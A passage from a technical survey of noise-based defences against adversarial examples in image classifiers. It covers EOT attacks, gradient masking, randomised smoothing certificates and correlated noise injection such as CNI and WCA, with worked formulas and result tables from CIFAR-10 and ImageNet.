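where s is a bound on the standard deviation of the gradient. Averaging m draws per step turns the second term into s/√(mT), which depends only on the total number of gradients. The first term favours more steps. Spending the whole allowance on single-draw steps is then a sensible choice, as Gao and colleagues found. The formula is only a rough guide for PGD, which takes signed steps on a problem that isn't convex.

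### Noise that is harder to average out

EOT becomes worthwhile when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers that vote over many noisy copies of an image, using attacks aimed at a specific wrong label. At σ = 0.25, single-draw PGD did well given enough steps. At σ = 0.5, EOT with 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 single-draw steps. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) fits this pattern. Its detector of unfamiliar images uses noise of only σ = 0.1, and ordinary PGD on the underlying score damaged it more than EOT did.

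The number of draws can also change the result greatly. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a randomised defence that filters the image, and reports that raising the draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered the defence's accuracy by about 19 points at ε = 8/255. About six of those points were lost between 10 and 20 draws, so an attacker who stopped at 10 would have noticeably overrated the defence. Another defence, in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), combines predictions from randomly altered views of the image. When the attacker averaged over eight views, the defended model was only slightly more robust than the same model without the defence.

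Plain EOT can fail badly even with many draws. Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence from random image transformations, including several kinds of noise, and tuned it for robustness. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, plain EOT left the defence with 70.8% accuracy at ε = 16/255, while their own attack reduced it to 6.3%. That attack used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and so averages over steps as well as draws. It also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections and replaced the usual loss.

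The choice of loss matters because the usual one, −log p, divides each draw's gradient by p, the probability the network gives the correct class. Suppose p is 0.9 under one noise draw and 0.1 under another, and the perturbation changes both at the same rate. The second draw then counts nine times as much in the average, although the network already misclassifies the image under that draw. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the network's raw scores over the draws and maximised the gap between the best wrong class and the right one. The gradients also varied less from draw to draw.

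In the same paper, the defence kept 29.9% accuracy against the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 without any adversarial training, while an ordinary network fell to 0%. An adversarially trained network did much better, at 45.3%, and the defence's transformations did much more than add noise. Still, it is hard to attribute all of the defence's remaining accuracy to a hidden gradient, unless a better attack has yet to be found.

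Defenders can also try to increase the number of draws an attacker must average. *DIGN* (2026) trains a network so that different Gaussian draws give gradients in nearly unrelated directions. Over 100 CIFAR-10 images, the average absolute cosine between two such gradients (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.020, compared with 0.429 for a network trained with noise alone. For two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the average would be about 0.014. If we treat all the cosines as positive and the gradients as equally long, an attacker would need about 370 draws to estimate the average direction for the DIGN network as accurately as with ten draws for the other network.

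Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that limiting an attacker's computing power is not a meaningful defence, since a network doesn't become more robust because the attack takes ten times as long. But perpendicular gradients could do more than slow the attack. If a change that raises the loss under one draw of the noise does nothing under the next, a single perturbation may be unable to fool the network under most draws. The angles alone can't settle this, because it also depends on how large the average gradient is.

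### Should the attacker know the draw?

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found the same problem in defences that add Gaussian noise to an image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before classification. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one such defence had 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. When the attacker and the defender used exactly the same noise, accuracy fell to 23.7%. Yuezhang and Wei call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, which they say EOT cannot remove.

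Their explanation is that EOT attacks the network averaged over noise draws, but the perturbation is then tested on a single draw. Perturbations they made under two different fixed draws had a correlation of only 0.08. EOT raised the correlation with the best attack on a given draw to 0.17, which is still low.

However, calling the whole gap gradient masking goes too far. Write wrong(x + δ, η) for 1 if the network misclassifies the image under noise η and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

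E[ max over δ of wrong(x + δ, η) ] ≥ max over δ of E[ wrong(x + δ, η) ]

On the left, the attacker sees the noise before choosing the perturbation, whereas on the right the attacker must choose first, as in a real attack on a network that draws fresh noise. Matching the noise therefore gives the attacker an advantage that the usual threat model rules out. The true accuracy against an attacker who knows only the distribution probably lies between 23.7% and 59.3%. Part of that gap may be real protection, since an attacker who cannot predict the noise may have no perturbation that works under most draws.

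Keeping the draw secret has a drawback, which *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* calls the "Nag Factor". An attacker who needs only one success can submit the same image repeatedly. If the network is right with probability p each time, independently, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 0.9, the probability of being right ten times in a row is 35%. Repetition doesn't help against a deterministic network, because it gives the same answer every time.

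### The argument from invariance

Gao and colleagues make a broader argument that doesn't depend on any particular attack. Adding noise to the input reduces accuracy on clean images unless the network learns to ignore the noise. A network that ignores it completely is invariant, meaning that F(x + θ) = F(x) for every noise value θ. The noise then changes neither the network's output nor the attacker's gradients. In a companion article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that the apparent robustness comes from errors that the noise introduces.

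They illustrate this with a one-dimensional model. Half the points belong to class +1 and follow N(1, 1), and the other half belong to class −1 and follow N(−1, 1). The attacker can move a point by up to ε, and the defender adds θ drawn from N(1, σ²). The model has four stages:

1. The undefended classifier predicts the sign of x.
2. The defender adds the noise, and the classifier predicts the sign of x + θ.
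3. Retraining on noisy points moves the boundary, so the classifier predicts the sign of x + θ − 1.
4. A majority vote over many draws cancels the noise, and the classifier predicts the sign of x again.

With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the first-stage classifier gets Φ(1) = 0.84 of the points right without an attack and Φ(1 − 0.5) = 0.69 right under attack. Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified points that stay correct under attack, which is 0.69/0.84 = 0.82. At the second stage, the noise shifts class −1 onto the boundary, so the classifier gets half of that class wrong even before any attack. The table also gives the more common measure, the share of all points that are classified correctly under attack.

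| Stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, correctly classified points only | Robust accuracy, all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Noise added | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Retrained on the noise | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Majority vote | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

On their measure, noise makes the classifier more robust, and each step that restores clean accuracy reduces that gain. In the last column, however, the noise never helps, and robust accuracy recovers along with clean accuracy. The apparent gain arises because the noise makes the classifier misclassify many vulnerable points, which their measure then excludes. This supports the critics' view that the robustness was never real, but it undermines the trade-off between robustness and invariance that they infer from the model.

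Their theorem on this trade-off states that as the boundary moves towards its best position and voting then removes the noise, invariance strictly rises and robust accuracy strictly falls. The proof sets σ = 1 and ε = 1. With that attack budget, exactly half of all points remain correct under attack at every stage, so robust accuracy on their measure is 0.5 divided by clean accuracy, and it falls only because clean accuracy rises.

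The noise in the model also has a mean of 1, whereas the earlier noise defences use a mean of zero. With zero-mean noise, the boundary would already be in the right place, and the second and third stages would be the same. The return to the undefended classifier at the end also depends on the geometry. Voting over symmetric noise doesn't move a boundary that is a single point on a line, but it can move the curved boundaries between image classes, for instance by removing a thin sliver of the wrong class close to an image. *Randomness in ML Defenses* attributes the robustness of one voting defence to this pooling of nearby predictions.

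The invariance argument is strong against fresh noise at prediction time but much weaker against the defenders' claim that noise regularises the network during training. A network that gave the same answer for every small θ would also give it for every small adversarial change, so it would be robust without noise at prediction time. Training on random draws falls far short of that because it hardly ever produces the directions that an attacker looks for.

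Gao and colleagues also tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10. They attacked networks that add Gaussian noise to the input, both before and after training them on noisy images. Each attack aimed for one particular wrong label at ε = 8/255, using 100 steps with 20 noise draws per step.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
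| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The attack did work better after training, as they predicted. But most of the untrained networks had accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so an attacker's failure to steer them to a chosen label is weak evidence of robustness. The networks trained on noise are more informative. As σ rose, attack success fell from 63.1% to 12.3%, even though the attacker averaged over the noise. Clean accuracy also fell, and an attacker who accepted any wrong label would have succeeded more often, but these figures don't look like those of a defence that only hides the gradient.

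The theory and most of the experiments concern noise added to the input. Gao and colleagues say they cannot comment on other stochastic defences, though they expect their findings to carry over because activation pruning failed in the same way. PNI and Learn2Perturb fall outside the theorem because they put noise inside the network and combine it with adversarial training. Gao and colleagues also allow some exceptions for input noise, which can hinder a black-box attacker who has few queries and help certify that a prediction is robust against a white-box attacker.

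## The case for using independent noise to prove robustness

Independent Gaussian noise can also be used to prove robustness. The defender measures how often a classifier's answer stays the same under random noise, then calculates a distance within which no perturbation can change that answer. The proof covers every perturbation within that distance, so it holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the noise distribution and averages gradients with EOT for as long as they like. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee out to a stated distance. It is therefore a lower limit on true robustness, whereas robust accuracy is an upper limit.

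The proof rests on the same geometry that makes random noise a poor way to find adversarial examples.

### Why random noise misses adversarial examples

Suppose the defender adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d values in an image. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d, but its component along any one direction chosen in advance is typically only about σ. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072 values, scaled here from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image by about 5.5 in total but only about 0.1 towards or away from a particular adversarial example.

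Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, relate the error rate in noise to the distance of the nearest error. If the boundary between the right class and the wrong ones is flat, and the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, then:

distance = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives a distance to the error of 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. The network classifies 99% of these heavily altered images correctly, yet it fails on a well-chosen change 24 times shorter than the noise. This happens because the images have so many input values. With only three, the same noise would have a length of about 0.17, less than the distance to the error.

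Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction, whether the network had ordinary, noise or adversarial training. The formula can still be far off. For one ImageNet picture, it predicted an error of a particular class at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

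The formula also explains why a defender learns so little from testing a network on random noise. To keep the nearest error 0.5 away, a common ℓ2 budget, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to be about one in 3.5 million. Testing a few thousand noisy copies would probably reveal no errors in that network, or in one with an error rate a hundred times higher.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack fooled them on 90% of test images. Sutton and colleagues then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to five times as long as the adversarial one, and only 2.6% of the images were misclassified even once. At ten times the length, 41% were. They conclude that additive noise is an inefficient way to remove adversarial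 examples during training or detect them during testing, and that defenders need adversarial training. In their own experiments, training with large noise hardly reduced the networks' vulnerability and made them much less accurate.

They also criticise methods that use noise to certify robustness, arguing that the number of noise samples needed to find one error grows exponentially with the dimension d. That holds if the noise keeps the same total length as d grows, because its spread in each direction then shrinks. If the standard deviation in each direction, σ, stays the same, the error rate near a flat boundary depends only on the distance to the boundary divided by σ. More importantly, certification doesn't require the defender to find an adversarial example.

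### From a vote to a guarantee

A low error rate in noise can't prove that a network is robust, because a tiny pocket of errors may lie right beside the image where random draws almost never land. Randomised smoothing deals with this by replacing the classifier. The defender takes any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

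g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

A tiny pocket of errors now wins only a tiny share of the votes.

Lécuyer and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this kind in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a published statistic, and they used the same mathematics to limit how much a few altered pixels can affect a prediction. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), Li, Wang and colleagues proved a larger safe distance using Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They stress that their guarantee requires noise at prediction time, whereas earlier attempts to get adversarial robustness by adding noise only during training had failed.

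Both guarantees understated the true safe distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Their argument, for two classes, runs as follows:

1. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation of length r shifts the whole cloud by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily.
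2. Suppose class A wins a share p_A of the votes before the shift. Among all the base classifiers that would produce this share, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.
3. For that worst classifier, the share falls to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ ). Any other classifier keeps at least as much.
4. Class A therefore still wins as long as this share is above one half, which means r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

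With more than two classes, the runner-up's share p_B also matters, and the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

With two classes, R equals the flat-boundary distance from Ford and colleagues, but it holds for every base classifier. Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest distance anyone can guarantee from the votes alone, because for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer.

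With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74, so this guarantee covers little more than a third of that distance. A radius of 0.64 guarantees the answer against changes of up to about 3/255 per pixel value. To reach 1.74 at the same σ, class A would need 99.975% of the votes.

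Random Self-Ensemble had already used a similar vote, but without a proof. Voting gives the attacker a fixed target. This is not a problem for smoothing, because its guarantee covers the vote itself and doesn't depend on the attacker overlooking anything.

The third step also applies to networks that answer from a single noisy input. With σ = 0.5 and a 10% error rate on the clean image, a perturbation of length 0.25 can raise the error rate to at most 22%. This bound limits the attacker's gain, the quantity that Eustratiadis and colleagues proposed in 2021, and shows that input noise can lower the attacker's best chance of success. The bound soon stops being useful, though, because at a length of 1.74 it allows an error rate of almost 99%.

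### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower confidence limit on p_A, that class's share of the votes. They treat all remaining votes as votes for the runner-up. The method abstains if the limit on p_A isn't above one half. The chance of a false guarantee for an image is at most 0.1%. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

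Predicting a class without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the method abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which may bring the top two classes so close that the defender often abstains, even though the true majority hasn't changed.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the confidence limit on p_A stays just below 1, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ, or about 3.2σ with 10,000 votes. A large radius therefore requires a large σ, but strong noise destroys detail that the classifier relies on. On ImageNet, a model with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. At radius 3.0, the best model used σ = 1.0 and had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy.

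Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images, as Zantedeschi and colleagues had done, but specifically to raise the winning class's share of the votes.

The guarantee also depends on counting every noisy copy. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) consider a system that discards the copies on which the classifier is unsure. If it discards 90% of the copies and one class wins 90% of the rest, that class has won only 9% of all the copies. A defender who puts 0.9 into the formula may certify a radius within which the classifier's answer changes. In the paper's one-dimensional example, this mistake gives a radius of 0.19 for a point only 0.1 from the boundary, while dividing by all the copies gives the correct radius of 0.1.

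Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. They calibrate a faster test on a sample of images so that, on average over future inputs, it has at most a 5% chance of approving an answer that an attacker has changed. On ImageNet, at the very small radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images, using 1,950 passes through the network per certificate. The faster test approved 56% with one pass, plus 50 to choose the class. But a guarantee that holds on average doesn't protect any particular image, and an attacker may target only one.

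### Whether the guarantee survives in high dimensions

Gaussian smoothing naturally gives an ℓ2 guarantee, whereas many attacks limit the change to each pixel value. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that the guaranteed change per value is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, √d is about 388, so even a radius of 3.0 guarantees the answer only against changes of up to about 2/255 per value.

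Other noise distributions don't solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers a broad class of distributions that draw each value independently. It proves that for any ℓp norm with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), or 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already shrinks at this rate, so another distribution in this class can improve the result only by a constant factor. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct vote, which would apply to correlated noise too. A defender can avoid this limit by collecting more information about the base classifier, but one such method is about 100 times slower.

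Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic, because larger images can tolerate stronger noise. If an image has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging each block of four neighbouring pixels halves the noise, so σ can double. The ℓ2 radius then doubles along with √d, so the guarantee per pixel value stays the same. This works only if the extra pixels mostly repeat what their neighbours show. Experiments on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have tended to use σ of 1 or less.

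The evidence that the ℓ2 guarantee also shrinks is weaker. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius that contains a factor of 1/√d, and infers that the radius shrinks as d grows. However, the bound multiplies that factor by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius grows roughly as σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d factor.

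### Guarantees from unequal noise

A guarantee doesn't require the same noise in every direction. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, *ANCER* proves that the answer stays the same for every perturbation δ that satisfies:

√( δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ) ≤ ½ · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The safe region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where the noise is strongest. We can derive this from Cohen and colleagues' theorem by rescaling the coordinates so that the noise has identity covariance, applying their radius, then undoing the rescaling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* also derives a guarantee for unequal variances, and lets the noise have a non-zero mean.

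The formula covers correlated noise, and the earlier example with two features shows its effect. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, independent noise with variance 1 gives a circle of radius 1.28. At a correlation of 0.9, the region stretches to 1.77 along the diagonal where both features change together but narrows to 0.41 across it, and its area falls by more than half. An attacker who can choose any direction would choose the narrow one. Correlation therefore improves an ℓ2 guarantee only if it increases the votes for class A enough to offset the narrowing, for instance by moving noise into directions that the classifier ignores.

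*ANCER* applies this idea without correlation, keeping Σ diagonal to save computation. For each test image, it starts from the best single σ, then adjusts the variances separately to enlarge the ellipsoid while trying to keep its shortest axis at least as long as the original radius. Certified accuracy improves even when we count only the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid. At radius 1.0, on the ImageNet network trained as Cohen and colleagues proposed, it rose from 41% with a fixed σ to 46% with the best σ for each image, and to 62% with separate variances.

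These gains have a serious drawback because the variances depend on the image. A perturbed image may receive different noise from the original, and the certificates for the two images may conflict at the same point. To prevent this, the system has to store every region it has certified and check new images against them, which makes its answers depend on the images it processed earlier. Its designers consider the system suitable for offline use, where prediction time isn't critical.

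### The strongest recent certificates

Much of the later progress came from improving the base classifier. In denoised smoothing, a diffusion model removes most of the noise before the image reaches the classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together serve as f. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives slightly unnatural images. They searched for the noise that made this error most harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

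In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose a separate σ for each image without using a memory. They prove that the usual guarantee still holds if σ is constant in the region around the image. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that the choice won't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10, this raised the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds.

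The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet by ℓ2 radius. A dash means that the main results omit that radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | – | 19% | 12% |
| *ANCER*, same training method | 70% | 62% | 61% | 42% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

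Hedayatnia and colleagues have the best results without a memory, but they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points. They also used different noise levels for small and large radii, whereas Sun and colleagues used one system throughout. *ANCER* (2021) does about as well as the best 2025 method at radii of 1.5 and above, but only when it uses its memory.

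*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0. These figures aren't comparable with the others because the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the values, and because the method calculates the effect of noise through a linear approximation of the network instead of counting the network's predictions on noisy inputs.

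On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. Guarantees for the standard budget of 8/255 per pixel value are far weaker. At radius 1.75, just enough to cover that budget, Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of images. A classifier that gave every image the same label would do better, since it would be right on 10% of the test set and no perturbation could change its answer. Hedayatnia and colleagues' method might also exceed 8.83% at that radius, since it certified more images than Sun and colleagues' method at smaller radii.

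By comparison, the most robust model in Bunzel's survey kept 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The gap exaggerates the weakness of smoothing, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.75 also contains many changes that exceed the per-pixel budget. But independent input noise has so far provided very little proven robustness at the budget most noise defences use.

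## The case for correlated noise

From 2018 onwards, several research groups turned from independent noise to correlated noise. Critics had just shown that attackers could average the noise out, but none of the groups gave this as their reason for the change.

Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, who developed Coloured Noise Injection (CNI) in 2020, argued by analogy with variational dropout, which regularises a network by learning how much noise to add to its weights. Variational dropout had worked better with correlated noise, but PNI had tried only independent noise. Eustratiadis and colleagues, who developed Weight-Covariance Alignment (WCA) in 2021, objected that most earlier noise defences needed adversarial training, which is slow, that many had no theory behind them, and that all added noise to each feature independently. They wanted a "richer noise distribution" and a tighter bound on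 how much an attack could raise the error rate. Preble and colleagues wanted to know whether the correlated noise in animal brains serves a purpose.

Researchers considered gradient masking only as something to rule out after building the defence. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues concluded from their tests that noise injection gives true robustness, and Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged the gradient over 50 noise draws in their attacks. In principle, correlation doesn't prevent such averaging. The derivation of EOT works for any noise density that doesn't depend on the image, so an attacker who knows Σ can draw correlated noise as easily as the defender can. If correlation helps, it must do so by changing what the network learns or how much a perturbation can achieve.

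### Penalising the directions that attacks use

The idea of using correlations first appeared in a defence that adds no noise. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, started from the hypothesis that adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting or too little data. They worried that adversarial training could also overfit to whichever attack the trainer used. They therefore measured how the changes to different pixels are correlated in adversarial perturbations, then trained the network to be less sensitive to changes with that pattern.

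Let ξ be a random perturbation with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If ξ is small, the average loss is approximately:

E[ −log p(x + ξ) ] ≈ −log p(x) + ½ · gᵀΣg

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and g is the gradient of log p with respect to the image. The last term becomes a penalty in training, which has the effect of training on many noisy examples without having to draw them. It penalises slope, which is closer to what robustness requires than the curvature penalty derived in Random Self-Ensemble. To derive the slope penalty, Roth and colleagues drop a term that depends on the curvature of p, on the assumption that the classifier is already close to the best possible one.

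If Σ is the identity matrix, the penalty is half the squared length of the gradient and treats all directions alike. With a full matrix, it is largest for slopes along the directions that attacks tend to use. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute adversarial perturbations for a batch of images.
2. Update a running estimate of Σ, giving the new batch a weight of 0.1 and the previous estimate 0.9.
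3. Rescale the estimate so that its average variance matches that of the images.
4. Update the network's weights on clean images, with the penalty added to the loss.

The perturbations had only short-range correlations. Neighbouring pixels tended to change together, but the correlation faded with distance much faster than in the images. Roth and colleagues could therefore save memory by storing the covariance as a function of the distance between two pixels.

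The full matrix helped against random noise with long-range correlations. In one test on CIFAR-10, the noise had the same covariance as the images, and an image counted as correct only if it was classified correctly under all 100 draws of noise. Accuracy was 65.8% with the full matrix, 48.7% with the identity matrix and 46.5% without a defence. Against white-box PGD at ε = 8/255, however, accuracy was 10.0% with the full matrix, 11.2% with either the identity matrix or no defence, and 40.5% with adversarial training.

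Roth and colleagues had kept the penalty weak enough to preserve clean accuracy. Stronger penalties helped at ε = 4/255 but lowered clean accuracy by about four points. The two matrices again performed almost identically, at 47.2% for the full matrix and 46.7% for the identity. Roth and colleagues expected little difference here because the attacks' correlations are so short-range.

### Coloured Noise Injection

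The next step was to inject correlated noise into the network itself. *ASNI* (2019) proposed a general training method that multiplies a layer's activations by correlated Gaussian noise with a mean of 1. CNI applied the idea to adversarial robustness by replacing PNI's independent noise with correlated noise.

A full covariance matrix for the noise on a network's weights would be enormous. A convolution layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, so its covariance matrix has about 680 million distinct entries. CNI restricts the matrix to a form that needs far fewer:

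Σ = Λ + VVᵀ

For N noise values, Λ is an N × N diagonal matrix that gives each value some independent noise. V is an N × M matrix, where M is small, and supplies all the correlations. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues used M = 5 in their main experiments, which for this layer means about 221,000 numbers. To sample the noise, the network computes:

ε = Λ^(1/2) · ε_D + V · ε_C

Both ε_D and ε_C contain independent standard Gaussian numbers. ε_D has N entries, one for each noise value, and ε_C must have M, one for each column of V. The CNI paper gives both vectors N entries, but then the product V · ε_C is undefined unless M equals N.

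Each column of V is a fixed pattern across the values, and a single random number sets how strongly that pattern appears in each draw. For example, if Λ has 0.1 in both diagonal entries and V is a single column containing 0.949 twice, each value has variance 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and the covariance between them is 0.9. This is the two-feature example from the first section, with one shared random number producing all the correlation.

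With M = 0, V disappears and only independent noise remains, so Zheltonozhskii and colleagues describe PNI as the rank-zero case of CNI. PNI is narrower than that, because it learns a single noise strength for each layer, while Λ could give every value its own variance. If CNI uses that freedom, any improvement over PNI might come partly from the unequal variances rather than the correlations.

CNI learns Λ and V through adversarial training. According to Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, weaker noise lowers the loss on clean images and stronger noise lowers the loss on adversarial ones, so training balances the two. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-4, the noise grew so strong that training became very slow, and they had to add a penalty on the entries of V. As with PNI, the noise may have grown partly because it weakened the adversarial images that PGD generated for training.

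### Aligning the noise with the weights

WCA is the only one of these noise-injection defences derived from a theorem about attacks. It adds noise to the last hidden layer, just before the final classification:

h(x) = W( f(x) + z ) + b, with z drawn from N(0, Σ)

The function f covers every layer up to that point. W and b are the weights and biases of the final layer, and each row of W is the weight vector wᵢ for one class. Eustratiadis and colleagues first reduce the number of features, to 32 for datasets with 10 classes and to 256 for datasets with 100 classes, which keeps Σ small enough to learn in full.

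The covariance matrix is Σ = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular (all entries above the diagonal are zero). To sample z, the network multiplies L by a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. In the two-feature example, the rows of L are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436). Any L gives a valid covariance matrix, so gradient descent can freely adjust the entries of L on and below the diagonal. For 32 features, L has only 528 such entries.

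The theorem covers two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with a single weight vector w. The network predicts the sign of h(x). The theorem states that:

G ≤ Δ / √( 2π · wᵀΣw )

G is the attacker's gain, the largest rise in error probability that a perturbation within the budget can cause. Δ is a limit on how far such a perturbation can move the network's output when the noise is off. The quantity wᵀΣw is the variance of the noise once it reaches the output. The proof is short:

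1. The noise changes the output by wᵀz, a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw).
2. Let m be the noise-free margin, y(wᵀf(x) + b), which is positive if the noise-free network is right. The noisy network is wrong with probability Φ(−m/s).
3. An attack can lower the margin by at most Δ, so the error probability under attack is at most Φ((Δ − m)/s).
4. The slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The two probabilities therefore differ by at most 0.4 × Δ/s.

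Increasing wᵀΣw tightens the bound, and correlation can increase it without raising the total variance of the noise. Suppose w = (0.71, 0.71), so that the output depends on the sum of two features, and fix the total variance at 2. With a diagonal covariance matrix, wᵀΣw is half the total variance, so it equals 1 however the defender divides the noise between the features. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, it rises to 1.9. If Δ = 0.5, the bound on the attacker's gain falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

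The third step of the proof also bears on gradient masking. With two classes, the perturbation that lowers the noise-free margin most is also the best attack on the noisy network, because Φ always increases. An attacker can therefore prepare the attack on their own copy with the noise switched off, and it will be just as effective. With more classes, the noise can change which wrong class comes closest to winning, so the best perturbation may differ.

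### A small gap can hide a high error rate

The theorem limits the gap between the clean and attacked error rates, not the attacked error rate itself. A classifier that flips a coin is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it has no gap. Adding unlimited noise to WCA would turn it into such a classifier and shrink the bound to zero.

The table shows the difference numerically, using the proof's formulas with the same w and total variance, and an attack that lowers the margin by the full Δ = 0.5.

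| Correlation | wᵀΣw | Bound on the gap | Clean error, m = 1 | Attacked error, m = 1 | Attacked error, m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 57.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.14 | 23.4% | 35.8% | 55.8% |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1% | 5.7% | 73.6% |

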